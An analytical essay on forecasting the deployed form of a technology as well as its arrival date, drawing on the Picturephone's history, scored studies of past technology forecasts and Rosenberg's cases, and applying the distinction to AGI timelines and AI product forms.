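# Forecasting the form in which a technology is deployed, and not only when it arrives

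## The difference between forecasting an invention and forecasting its use

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, when, and what will follow. Companies do it before investing in factories and networks, governments do it before writing rules, and a small research field now does it for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the well-known questions in that field are about when something will happen. Dates matter, but a forecaster can get the date right and still be badly wrong about what companies will sell, who will use it, who will pay and what harm it will do.

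Three terms help distinguish the two kinds of forecast. A *capability* is what a technology can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone sells or uses it. A capability's *arrival* is the first time it demonstrably exists. A technology's *deployed form* is the way people use it, and a full description includes six parts: the product, the user, the purpose, the payer, the degree of autonomy (how much the technology does without a person) and who is accountable for errors.

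A hospital might buy a program that spots tumours on medical scans as a second check on a radiologist, who still signs the report and is responsible for missed tumours. An app company might instead offer the same program free to worried people at home, with no doctor involved, and make money by selling advertisements to clinics. The capability and arrival date are the same in both cases, but the likely harms, legal questions and finances differ greatly. Sometimes a change in who pays is enough to change how a technology is used, as happened with radio when advertisers began funding it.

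### The video telephone

The idea of seeing the person at the other end of the line is almost as old as the telephone. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* traces it to an 1878 cartoon in the British magazine *Punch*. By 1956 Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a crude test system that sent one image every two seconds. In 1964 AT&T showed the public a complete system, the Picturephone. Visitors to the New York World's Fair could place video calls to Disneyland in California, and a market research agency interviewed them afterwards. According to the Early Television Foundation's *Bell Systems Picturephones*, people found the equipment too bulky, the controls unfriendly and the picture too small. But the system worked, so a forecast of dialled video calls by the mid-1960s would have been correct.

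AT&T first sold Picturephone calls from public booths, which it opened that year in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27. The company said it could not yet serve homes or offices, partly because a single picture took up the bandwidth of 125 voice calls, according to Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket*. People made 71 calls from the booths in the first six months and none in the final year, according to Flashbak, a popular-history website.

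*The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of Bell Labs' magazine from mid-1969, sets out AT&T's larger plan. Julius Molnar, the executive vice president, predicted that before the end of the century the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary, perhaps easing city traffic. Irwin Dorros, who directed network planning, expected large corporations to buy first because executives in scattered offices already needed to talk to one another. He expected households to follow gradually. Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, was trying out 41 sets in Pittsburgh and New York, and Dorros described its users as enthusiastic.

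Molnar also forecast what people would use video calls for. He noticed that newcomers mostly imagined showing documents or objects to the other person, or worried about how they would look. He took these for first reactions, and reported that regular users had learned that the main value was seeing the other person's face. But the regular users he cited were calling between Bell Labs and AT&T's own headquarters, so they were very unrepresentative of telephone customers in 1969.

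Commercial service began in Pittsburgh in the summer of 1970, with 38 sets at eight companies, according to the archive Historic Pittsburgh. New York was supposed to launch too but dropped out because its network could not handle the service. TechSpot's *Watch the world's first video conferencing call* (2020) gives the price as $150 for installation and then $160 a month, which covered 30 minutes of calls. The monthly fee works out to $5.33 a minute for a customer who used the whole allowance, the same as the lowest rate at the booths, which had drawn little demand.

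AT&T officials predicted that the company's videophone would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. After a year Pittsburgh had 33 sets. By 1973, Engadget reports, only about 450 were in use nationwide, and AT&T abandoned its national marketing effort that year. It had spent roughly $500 million on development, or about $1.1 million for every set in use. A $1,500 colour model flopped in 1992, and other companies' videophones did no better.

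Video calling then arrived in a form that AT&T had not planned to sell. By the mid-2000s, anyone with a computer and a broadband connection could add a webcam for $50 to $100, install a free program such as Skype, and call anyone else who had it. Carey and Elton (2010) point out in *When Media Are New* that the picture and sound were markedly worse than the original Picturephone's. They also thought that video calls still played very little part in general communication, even though they were almost free. They found video calling used mostly by families: grandmothers and small grandchildren, soldiers in Iraq and their relatives, and Ecuadorian immigrants in New York who paid a storefront $1.50 a minute to see people back home.

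Ten years later, the pandemic moved activities ranging from board meetings to children's play dates onto video. In *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, Young (2020) quotes the computer scientist Chris Harrison, who thought the technology spread suddenly because many people already had some exposure to it and the whole of society now needed it.

| Part of the form | AT&T's plan, 1969–70 | Common form by 2020 |
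|---|---|---|
| Product | A special desk set with its own extra wiring | Software on computers and phones people already owned |
| User | Executives in large companies, households later | Families first, then offices and households generally |
| Purpose | Seeing a face during an ordinary telephone call | Family calls and group meetings |
| Payer | The subscriber, by the month | Often nobody, for the call itself |
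| Autonomy | None; a person at each end | None; a person at each end |
| Who answers for faults | AT&T, which owned the network and the equipment | Software company, internet provider and device owner, each for a part |

The autonomy row never changes, so we can't learn anything about that part of a technology's form from the video telephone. For AI, autonomy may be the part that matters most.

In the early 1970s the Swedish manufacturer L. M. Ericsson tested a different design from AT&T's, a modular videophone built to show documents and objects over short distances, such as across a company campus. Carey and Elton suspect that this suited business users better. Some of AT&T's own trial users had trouble discussing documents over its videophone. One of them, quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The Echo of Innovation*, complained about discussing large volumes of statistical tables when neither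 party had copies of the other's. The newcomers whose first reactions Molnar discounted may have been partly right. But Ericsson decided that its version was not worth launching, so a better guess about what people would use a videophone for did not lead to a commercial product.

### Why the Picturephone failed

A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager who became a professor of communication, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the Picturephone's failure. He argued that seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and made it worse for some users. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* recounts that when he polled his lecture audiences, some people wanted to see the person they were calling, but almost nobody wanted to be seen, and a fair number said they would pay extra *not* to have video. Noll also blamed the company's research,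 because he thought that once top management has committed to a product, the staff pass only the encouraging findings upward.

Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll had overstated the failure. They pointed to field trials in which people kept using video phones, and predicted that home use would consist mainly of routine social calls. This forecast of the form of use was a good one for the families who took up webcams in the following decade.

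In *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, Cliff Wymbs and Steve Schnaars (2004) drew several lessons from the case, most of them warnings that growth may come late, or stay small, whatever the press says. The most useful lesson is that innovations involving complex systems face more hurdles than products that stand alone. A refrigerator works for its first buyer, but a Picturephone was useless until somebody else bought one. AT&T also had to supply three pairs of wires to each customer, an amplifier for every mile of line and new switching equipment. Pittsburgh had 38 sets and no long-distance service, so a subscriber there could reach at most 37 other sets, some of them in the same building.

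The historian Kenneth Lipartito objected to the word "failure" for AT&T's Picturephone. He saw innovation as a gradual process of enrolling users and building a platform on which others can develop further products. *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), a review of his article *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), takes from it that AT&T never recruited the first enthusiasts who might have spread the habit. The idea behind the project, a single network for voice, data, text and video, survived anyway and became the internet. Bell Labs' plans partly support him, since the 1969 design already let a customer dial a computer and read its answers on the screen. But almost any failed product can count as a precursor given enough time, and this view would not have helped an AT&T executive decide in 1970 how many sets to build.

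How far do these accounts really compete? The failures of the 1990s look like support for Noll, since the price had fallen and people still stayed away. But a $1,500 videophone is useless unless one's friends spend $1,500 too, so those failures fit Wymbs and Schnaars just as well. The better evidence for Noll comes from the years before 2010, when the software was free, the network was already there for other reasons, and most people still preferred to talk without pictures. The pandemic then undid the strong version of his claim. People's reluctance to appear on camera was real, and it gave way once the alternative was not meeting at all. Carey and Elton suggest that a full post-mortem would have found "multiple organ failure", which seems about right. It also makes the forecaster's job look harder, because several things had to change before the form could settle, and hardly anyone in 1970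 was in a position to forecast all of them. (One case can't show how often forecasters go wrong in this way; that takes a scored sample of old predictions.)

### Three stages, and two forecasters who can both be right

Much the same confusion runs through forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

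1. *Capability existence*: the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
2. *Operational deployment*: the point at which widely used products or workflows include the capability, before there are broad effects on society.
3. *Onset of societal transformation*: the point at which the capability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

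Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore seem to disagree, but they could both be right. Similarly, an engineer in 1960 could have correctly predicted video calls within ten years, while a sceptic correctly predicted that offices would not depend on them for fifty years.

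Even within one survey, forecasts can differ widely depending on what respondents are asked to predict. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Forecasts have moved a lot since 2023.

The length of the gap between stages is uncertain. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, because a company can distribute software over the internet almost at once. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. That seems fair, although the ChatGPT figure measures adoption rather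 than productivity gains, and signing up for a website is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory.

The three stages give dates for a technology but not its form, meaning the products and workflows that will contain it. A planner at AT&T could have predicted all three dates for video calling correctly and still have made the mistake of ordering a million desk sets.

### One capability, several AI products

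In AI, the choice of form is easiest to see in language models. A *language model* is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training, it can follow instructions, answer questions and write code. Companies can sell these abilities in quite different forms.

A *chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, is a product in which a person types a message and the model replies. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A developer can also sell *access through a programming interface* (an API), so that other companies' software can send requests to the model and those companies pay by usage. Their customers may never learn which model the product uses, or that it uses one at all. A company can also add the model to a product people already use, such as a word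 processor or a search engine.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a new AI capability will arrive by a given date. She thinks one of these four forms will lead the market, and she makes a conditional forecast for each, which is the chance that it leads if the capability arrives. To get the chance that the capability arrives and a particular form leads, she multiplies that form's conditional chance by 90%. The figures are invented for illustration.

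| Leading form | Chance if the capability arrives | Overall chance by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in existing software | 50% | 0.9 × 0.50 = 45% |
| Chatbot | 25% | 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% |
| Agent | 15% | 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5% |
| Programming interface | 10% | 0.9 × 0.10 = 9% |
| The capability does not arrive | – | 10% |

The technology is almost certain to arrive, and its most likely form is twice as likely as the next. But that form has only a 45% chance, so a forecast that picks it will probably be wrong. People who feel sure that a technology is coming tend to extend that confidence to the product they have in mind, which these probabilities don't justify.

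Extra research would probably help the forecaster more if it were about the market than about whether the technology will arrive. Certainty about arrival would raise the favourite's overall probability only from 45% to 50%. If she left arrival at 90% but learned enough about the market to raise the favourite's chance given arrival from 50% to 80%, its overall probability would reach 72%.

So far she has named only the product. Suppose she also forecasts who will mainly use it and who will pay for it, and gives herself an 80% chance of being right on each, provided the earlier parts are right. The chance that all of this is right is 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 29%, and she has not yet forecast the product's purpose, how autonomous it will be, or who will be responsible for its errors.

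The sum holds only if the conditional chances refer to the form that leads *by the date in question*. If the market takes another five years to settle, the 45% is too high. She also has to say what "leading" means, since all four forms can exist side by side, and the one with the most users may not earn the most money.

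## How accurate past forecasts were about inventions and about their effects

Several researchers have scored large collections of old predictions, but most checked only whether an invention appeared. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is an early exception. It compared Americans' predictions from those years with what later happened, and scored predictions of technical changes separately from predictions of the changes' effects.

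*The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a sceptical review of expert forecasting, reports that Wise collected 1,556 published predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of effects were less accurate than predictions of technical changes. The difference was statistically significant but not necessarily large. If half the predictions were of each kind, a gap of about five percentage points would have been enough for significance.

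Wise also sorted the predictions into 18 areas, such as computers and factory automation. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a textbook on managing technology, reports that accuracy ranged from about 18% for housing to 78% for new materials. The median area scored 45%, and the middle half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%. The highest and lowest figures are each based on only about twenty predictions, so they may be due to chance. But housing might well be harder to predict, since a new material can succeed in a laboratory while a new kind of house needs builders, lenders and buyers.

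Wise found that forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. (Armstrong interprets the results as showing that people with relevant experience did slightly better.) People who predicted that things would stay the same were about as accurate as people who predicted change.

The form in which a technology is deployed, such as whether families own cars or hire them, is not quite the same as its effects, such as whether cars empty the city centres. But the effects usually depend on the form, so a forecaster who gets the form wrong will tend to get the effects wrong too.

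### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In a more recent project, described in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. He wanted people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for having been right about it. Arb ignored their fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction.

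Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and for the capability predictions among them. Subtracting the second from the first gives the totals for economy and culture. The table leaves out predictions that Arb found ambiguous.

| Writer | Capability predictions that were right | Economy and culture predictions that were right |
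|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capabilities, with an overall gap of about 16 percentage points. But Clarke supplied most of the predictions, and his capability predictions may have been easier. Karnofsky found that many of them concerned detailed points of rocketry, and thought that many of the correct ones amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb filled in the author's average. Still, the result agrees with Wise's, which came from different predictions and different scorers.

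Arb's categories don't correspond exactly to capability and form. In 1964, the year AT&T showed the Picturephone at the World's Fair, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to see the caller, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. Arb filed this under capability and marked it correct, but it is at least partly a forecast of purpose. It looks better than the forecast Julius Molnar made at Bell Labs five years later, when he dismissed showing documents as a beginner's idea.

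### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the long-term future, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the most respected books in professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate all 100.

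Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains how the panel worked. Eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds each gave every forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that had come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

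A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

That is a strict rule. If seven of the eight judges chose "Okay", meaning that the forecast had come true, and one chose "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. It would pass only if at least one of the seven had instead found it truly remarkable. Muehlhauser reports that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, so there may have been quite a few cases like this. The 45% figure therefore probably understates how many of the innovations existed by 2000.

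About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while in no other field were much more than half correct. Albright attributes the difference to computing and communications equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, a trend that continued. This seems plausible, but a forecaster can use such a trend mainly to predict more powerful and cheaper equipment, not what people will do with it.

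The four forecasts with the best ratings are mostly of this type:

- Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, both local and worldwide
- "Pervasive business use of computers"
- "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers"
- Many applications for lasers, from measuring and cutting to weapons

The computer forecast identifies who would use computers, but a company in 1967 could have fully believed it and still not known whether to expect rented time on a distant mainframe or a machine on every desk. The communications forecast would have been just as correct if every household had bought a Picturephone. The satellite forecast is more specific because it gives both a product and a place to use it, but it leaves open whether viewers would pay a subscription or watch advertisements. If the other correct forecasts in computing and communications were worded similarly,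 the 80% mostly measures accuracy about whether technologies would arrive, not about the form in which they would be deployed.

The four worst-rated forecasts were two about human hibernation, one about cheap missile defence, and one about using nuclear explosives for tasks such as mining, excavation and generating power. The hibernation forecasts failed because the capability never arrived. But nuclear explosives had existed for more than twenty years by 1967, so that forecast failed because it misjudged what people would be willing and able to use them for.

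Muehlhauser's main complaint is that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to appear, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance of appearing.

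He settles the question using the same book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on this one, each of the 100 innovations on the main list must have had a chance above 83%.

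This argument is fairly convincing, although it relies heavily on a loose phrase about betting, and Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Albright's strict scoring can't explain the difference, because 38 more forecasts would have to be judged correct for the list to reach 83%. Karnofsky draws a milder lesson from the same numbers. He thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, which is useful, and look foolish mainly because they present them with so much confidence.

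### What counts as a correct forecast

Other researchers have reported much higher or lower accuracy than Albright did, partly because they used different tests. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Like Albright, Kott and Perconti found information technology easier to forecast. Forecasts about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

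Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. They did not score by adoption, because an army may not buy a weapon in quantity until it has a war to fight, and they argued that adoption depends on "market and competitive conditions" as well as on a technology's maturity. Their choice is reasonable for people deciding which research to fund, but those conditions strongly influence the form in which a technology is deployed. Kott and Perconti also excluded their sources' forecasts about how armies would operate in 2020, which would have been better evidence about use. They remarked that many of these looked exceptionally prescient, so including them might not have lowered the score.

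Under a looser measure, a forecast counted as correct if research in that direction had advanced and was still attracting money, and 89% of the forecasts met it. A forecast of the videophone would have met this measure for much of the time that hardly anybody was buying one.

Mullins (2018) judged dates much more strictly in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, and managed to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. The success rate for *The Year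 2000* was about the same, at 12 out of 32.

Mullins uses flying cars to show how much a forecast's wording matters. Somebody who predicted that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right, because engineers had built some, but somebody who predicted that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. Many old forecasts don't specify whether a technology would exist or be commonplace, so the scorer has to decide which the forecaster meant.

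There is also a middle way, which is to set a level of adoption. Kott and Perconti describe a long-running forecasting project called TechCast, whose forecasts give the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Suppose that somebody in 1965 had predicted that office video telephones would be available in 1975. The three tests would give these results:

| Test | What happened | Result |
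|---|---|---|
| On sale or in use by the date (Kott and Perconti) | AT&T sold the service to Pittsburgh offices from 1970 | Right |
| Arrival within 30% of the forecast's length (Mullins) | It arrived in 1970, and the window was 1972 to 1978 | Wrong, because it came too early |
| 30% adoption by the date (TechCast) | About 450 sets were in use in 1973 | Wrong |

None of the tests distinguishes between video calls on a special desk set and video calls on a webcam. A test of adoption comes closer to measuring form than a test of existence does, but a technology can reach 30% of households as a product the forecaster never imagined.

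It also matters who scores the forecasts, because a forecaster scoring his own can usually find some product that fits his wording. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions, reviewed his own 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Karnofsky summarises two outside assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In the assessment for 2009, about as many were false or weakly false as were true or weakly true. In the assessment for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one. The longer horizon probably explains some of the decline, but it can't explain why Kurzweil and the outside assessors disagreed so much about 2009.

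### Vague wording and missing comparisons

Even careful reviewers sometimes have to guess what old forecasters meant. Mullins's team needed moderate or heavy interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they checked. One forecast from 1964 was that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Soldiers had been firing bazookas since 1942, so the team assumed they were misreading the forecast.

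Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives an example closer to the question of form. Another forecast from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast describes the invention fairly well, since it sounds a lot like the internet, but it is vague about the people who would use it. "Wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and the decade in which the forecast came true is different for each reading.

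If that is typical, the studies probably over-represent forecasts about the arrival of a technology. Mullins's team left out 326 of the 761 forecasts they considered usable, because they lacked either the time or good enough information to check them. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague, and rewrote cautious ones ("possible, if research goes well") as flat claims that the technology would be available. These choices seem more likely to exclude a forecast about who will use a device, and what for, than a forecast that the device will exist.

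A score of 45% is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Nobody in 1967 asked a group of informed people to go through Kahn and Wiener's list, so there is nothing to compare their forecasts with. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, assuming the predicted dates were spread evenly over 36 years and the events over 59. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find this comparison convincing. He seems right, since the realistic alternatives to an expert forecast are asking an ordinary person or extrapolating the current trend, and neither is random.

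Differences in difficulty also affect the comparison between forecasts of inventions and forecasts of their effects. Someone guessing at random whether an invention will appear has a one-in-two chance of being right, while someone guessing which of four products will lead the market has a one-in-four chance. The lower scores that Wise and Arb found for effects suggest that forecasts of effects are less reliable, but they don't prove that forecasters are less skilled at predicting effects. Reliability matters more than skill to someone deciding how much to trust a forecast.

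The choice of method may help in forecasting whether and when a technology arrives. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins later found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, although all but one of her expert forecasts came from a single document. Neither study compared how well the methods predicted what the product would be, who would use it or who would pay for it.

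### Lists of famous mistakes

Most people know about failed forecasts from collections of amusing ones. In one such list, Quartz concludes that experts tend to be right about the direction of change but systematically wrong about its pace and about a technology's specific form, main uses and social consequences. One example is the telephone, which early forecasters expected to carry music and lectures to subscribers. The conclusion may well be true, but a list of wrong predictions can't establish it, because its compiler had no reason to include correct ones, such as Kraut and Fish's forecast that people would use home video calls mainly to socialise.

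Measured accuracy can vary widely with the choice of examples. Steven Schnaars, who wrote *Megamistakes*, a book about optimistic forecasts that failed, put the accuracy of such forecasts at about 20%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by the novelist H. G. Wells were at least partly right, citing an article in *The Futurist* on Wells's "remarkable forecasts".

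*What we got wrong*, a collection from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), argues that the hard part of technological foresight is anticipating how people will relate to a technology. It cites Google Glass, internet-connected glasses that flopped, and text messaging, which began as a side feature of mobile phones and was an instant success. These are good examples, but the analysis deliberately covers only things that forecasters expected and that didn't happen. It also lists computer translation as a failed prediction, on the grounds that translation would always need a human translator. People now read machine translations every day with no translator involved, so at least this entry is out of date.

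The scored studies also miss cases like the text message. They all start with a set of predictions and check what became of them, so a product that nobody predicted can't lower anybody's score. Kott and Perconti consider this a deeper limitation than the problems of marking, and say that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one. This limitation could be especially serious for forecasts of form, because a forecaster who correctly predicted the mobile phone but never thought of text messages would get full marks.

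*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old technology predictions, comes closest to stating the difference between arrival and form directly. The writer's impression was that futurists have been far better at judging what will be feasible than at judging long-term social consequences or which successful prototypes will make commercial sense. The writer wished for a systematic survey to check this. One commenter warned that a researcher who doesn't choose predictions systematically may end up with only the people who were right or the people who were spectacularly wrong. The impression fits the results from Wise and Arb, which deserve more weight because they counted both hits and misses.

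The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg chose his well-known cases of inventions whose main uses nobody foresaw as illustrations, not as a sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters misjudge a technology's use. They are more helpful for finding out why, because a case history can show how an invention's use changed over the years.

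## How later inventions and unplanned uses change what a technology is for

It is natural to think that once an invention works, most of the uncertainty is over. The economist Joseph Schumpeter encouraged this view by calling the firms that follow an innovator "mere imitators", who only have to copy something that has already succeeded. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), Rosenberg argued that a working invention raises a new set of questions, most of them economic. He gave five main reasons why people misjudge what such an invention will be used for:

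- They see it in its first, crude form and can't tell how far later work will improve it.
- It may need a *complement*, which is another invention, skill or institution without which it has little use.
- They think of it as a supplement to the technology that it will later replace.
- Its biggest uses may be in an industry that its inventors know little about.
- Somebody has to notice a human need that it could meet at a price people will pay.

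Rosenberg thought "ignorance" was often a better word than "uncertainty", because nobody had even a rough idea of the probabilities. A forecaster choosing among four known forms of AI product can at least assign a probability to each, but someone listing the uses of the laser in the early 1960s would probably have missed most of them.

### The laser, the computer and the video recorder

People now use lasers for tasks as different as eye surgery and cutting cloth, but Rosenberg thought their most profound effect might be on telecommunications. Bell Labs' patent department at first refused to patent the laser. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on it, recalled the department explaining that the invention had little to do with the telephone business because light waves had never been important to communications.

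In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, opened in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables companies were laying in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

The laser wasn't much use for telephone calls without optical fibre. Crude fibre already existed in the early 1960s, and doctors were starting to use it to see inside the body, but it wasn't good enough to carry calls. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that doesn't discuss fibre at all. Bell's lawyers would have had to foresee much better fibre to foresee what the laser would do for telephones.

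This is a better excuse for the lawyers' forecast than for their decision. A patent application costs very little compared with a telephone network, so even a small chance that light would one day carry calls justified filing one.

The early computer is Rosenberg's main example of a technology that people judged by its first version. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes all working at the same time. Before 1950 the usual view was that a few computers could meet the whole world's demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg partly defends Watson. If computers had stayed like ENIAC, the market might well have stayed tiny. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become, largely thanks to the transistor. (When Bell Labs announced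 the transistor in 1948, *The New York Times* put the news in its weekly radio column and suggested that it might improve hearing aids.)

In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over 1 pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

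Howard Aiken, a Harvard physics instructor and computing pioneer, made a different kind of mistake. He knew the computer as well as almost anybody, but still thought of it as an instrument for scientists. In 1956 he said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with one for billing a department store's customers, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Some companies were already running their payrolls on computers by then.

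Uses in other industries are especially hard to foresee. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it purely as a pump. Later engineers adapted it to drive textile mills, ships and trains, and before the Civil War Americans used it mainly for transport. Steam power and computing are both what economists call *general-purpose technologies*, which are used across the economy and improved by many later inventions. Rosenberg suggests that computers changed air travel at least as much as the aviation industry's own research did. Airlines used them to sell seats, train pilots and choose flight paths. Choosing flight paths also depended on weather satellites, which came many years after the first computers.

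People also tend to see a new technology as a way to fill gaps in an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for canals, useful where the land was too difficult for a canal. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy".

The video recorder is a less familiar case because some people foresaw its main use. The American companies that pioneered it, RCA and Ampex, at first thought of it as equipment for television stations. Rosenberg reports that some American and Japanese developers knew the home market could be much larger. The crucial difference seems to have been that the Japanese companies were confident, from their manufacturing experience, that they could cut the cost and improve the performance enough for households to buy one. Matsushita and Sony made thousands of small improvements after the Americans had more or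 less given up. A forecaster in the 1960s who interviewed only people who foresaw home use could still have picked the wrong companies, or concluded from the Americans' difficulties that a home recorder was hopeless.

Rosenberg chose many of the century's most important innovations as his cases, so he leaves out inventions that did what their makers intended and nothing more.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, replying to Rosenberg in the same volume, didn't think people had lacked imagination. In the 1950s they imagined many things, including routine space travel and governments with total control over their citizens, and most of it was wrong. Mokyr compared technology to evolution, in which new variants keep appearing and some survive, but we can predict neither which will appear nor which will survive. He pointed out that 70% of new products that reach supermarket shelves are gone within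 12 months. That is a high failure rate for companies that had a finished product, a known price and customers they could interview.

Mokyr allowed for negative predictions, such as that a 300-pound insect would not survive, but said that narrowing down the possibilities isn't the same as predicting. That distinction seems too strict for anyone who forecasts in probabilities. If four forms of a product are equally likely and a forecaster can rule out two, the probability of each remaining form rises from 25% to 50%, which could easily be enough to change an investment decision.

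### How the telephone became a social device

Rosenberg's cases are mostly about inventors and companies, but customers did much to change what the telephone was for, against the wishes of the people selling it.

Telephone companies first sold the telephone as a business tool. Physicians and drugstores used it to process orders, and business owners had one installed at home so that people could reach them quickly. Claude Fischer, a sociologist who wrote a social history of the telephone, told WNYC Studios that for about its first fifty years the companies printed notices in their directories telling customers to keep calls short and practical. In *Gardez le contact!* (1990), Fischer traces this attitude to the telegraph. The telephone's promoters saw it as the telegraph's direct descendant and assumed that people would use it the same way.

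Customers used the telephone to chat anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) describes a 1909 survey in which a telephone company manager found that 30% of calls were "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average.

Social calls probably made up an even larger share of calling time than of the number of calls. If the other 70% of calls lasted two and a half minutes each (an invented figure), every 100 calls would include 225 minutes of gossip and 175 minutes of everything else, so gossip would account for 56% of the time. This is only one manager's survey, and a manager who disapproved of gossip may have overcounted it. Still, at least one person in the industry had measured the telephone's social use long before most companies tried to sell it.

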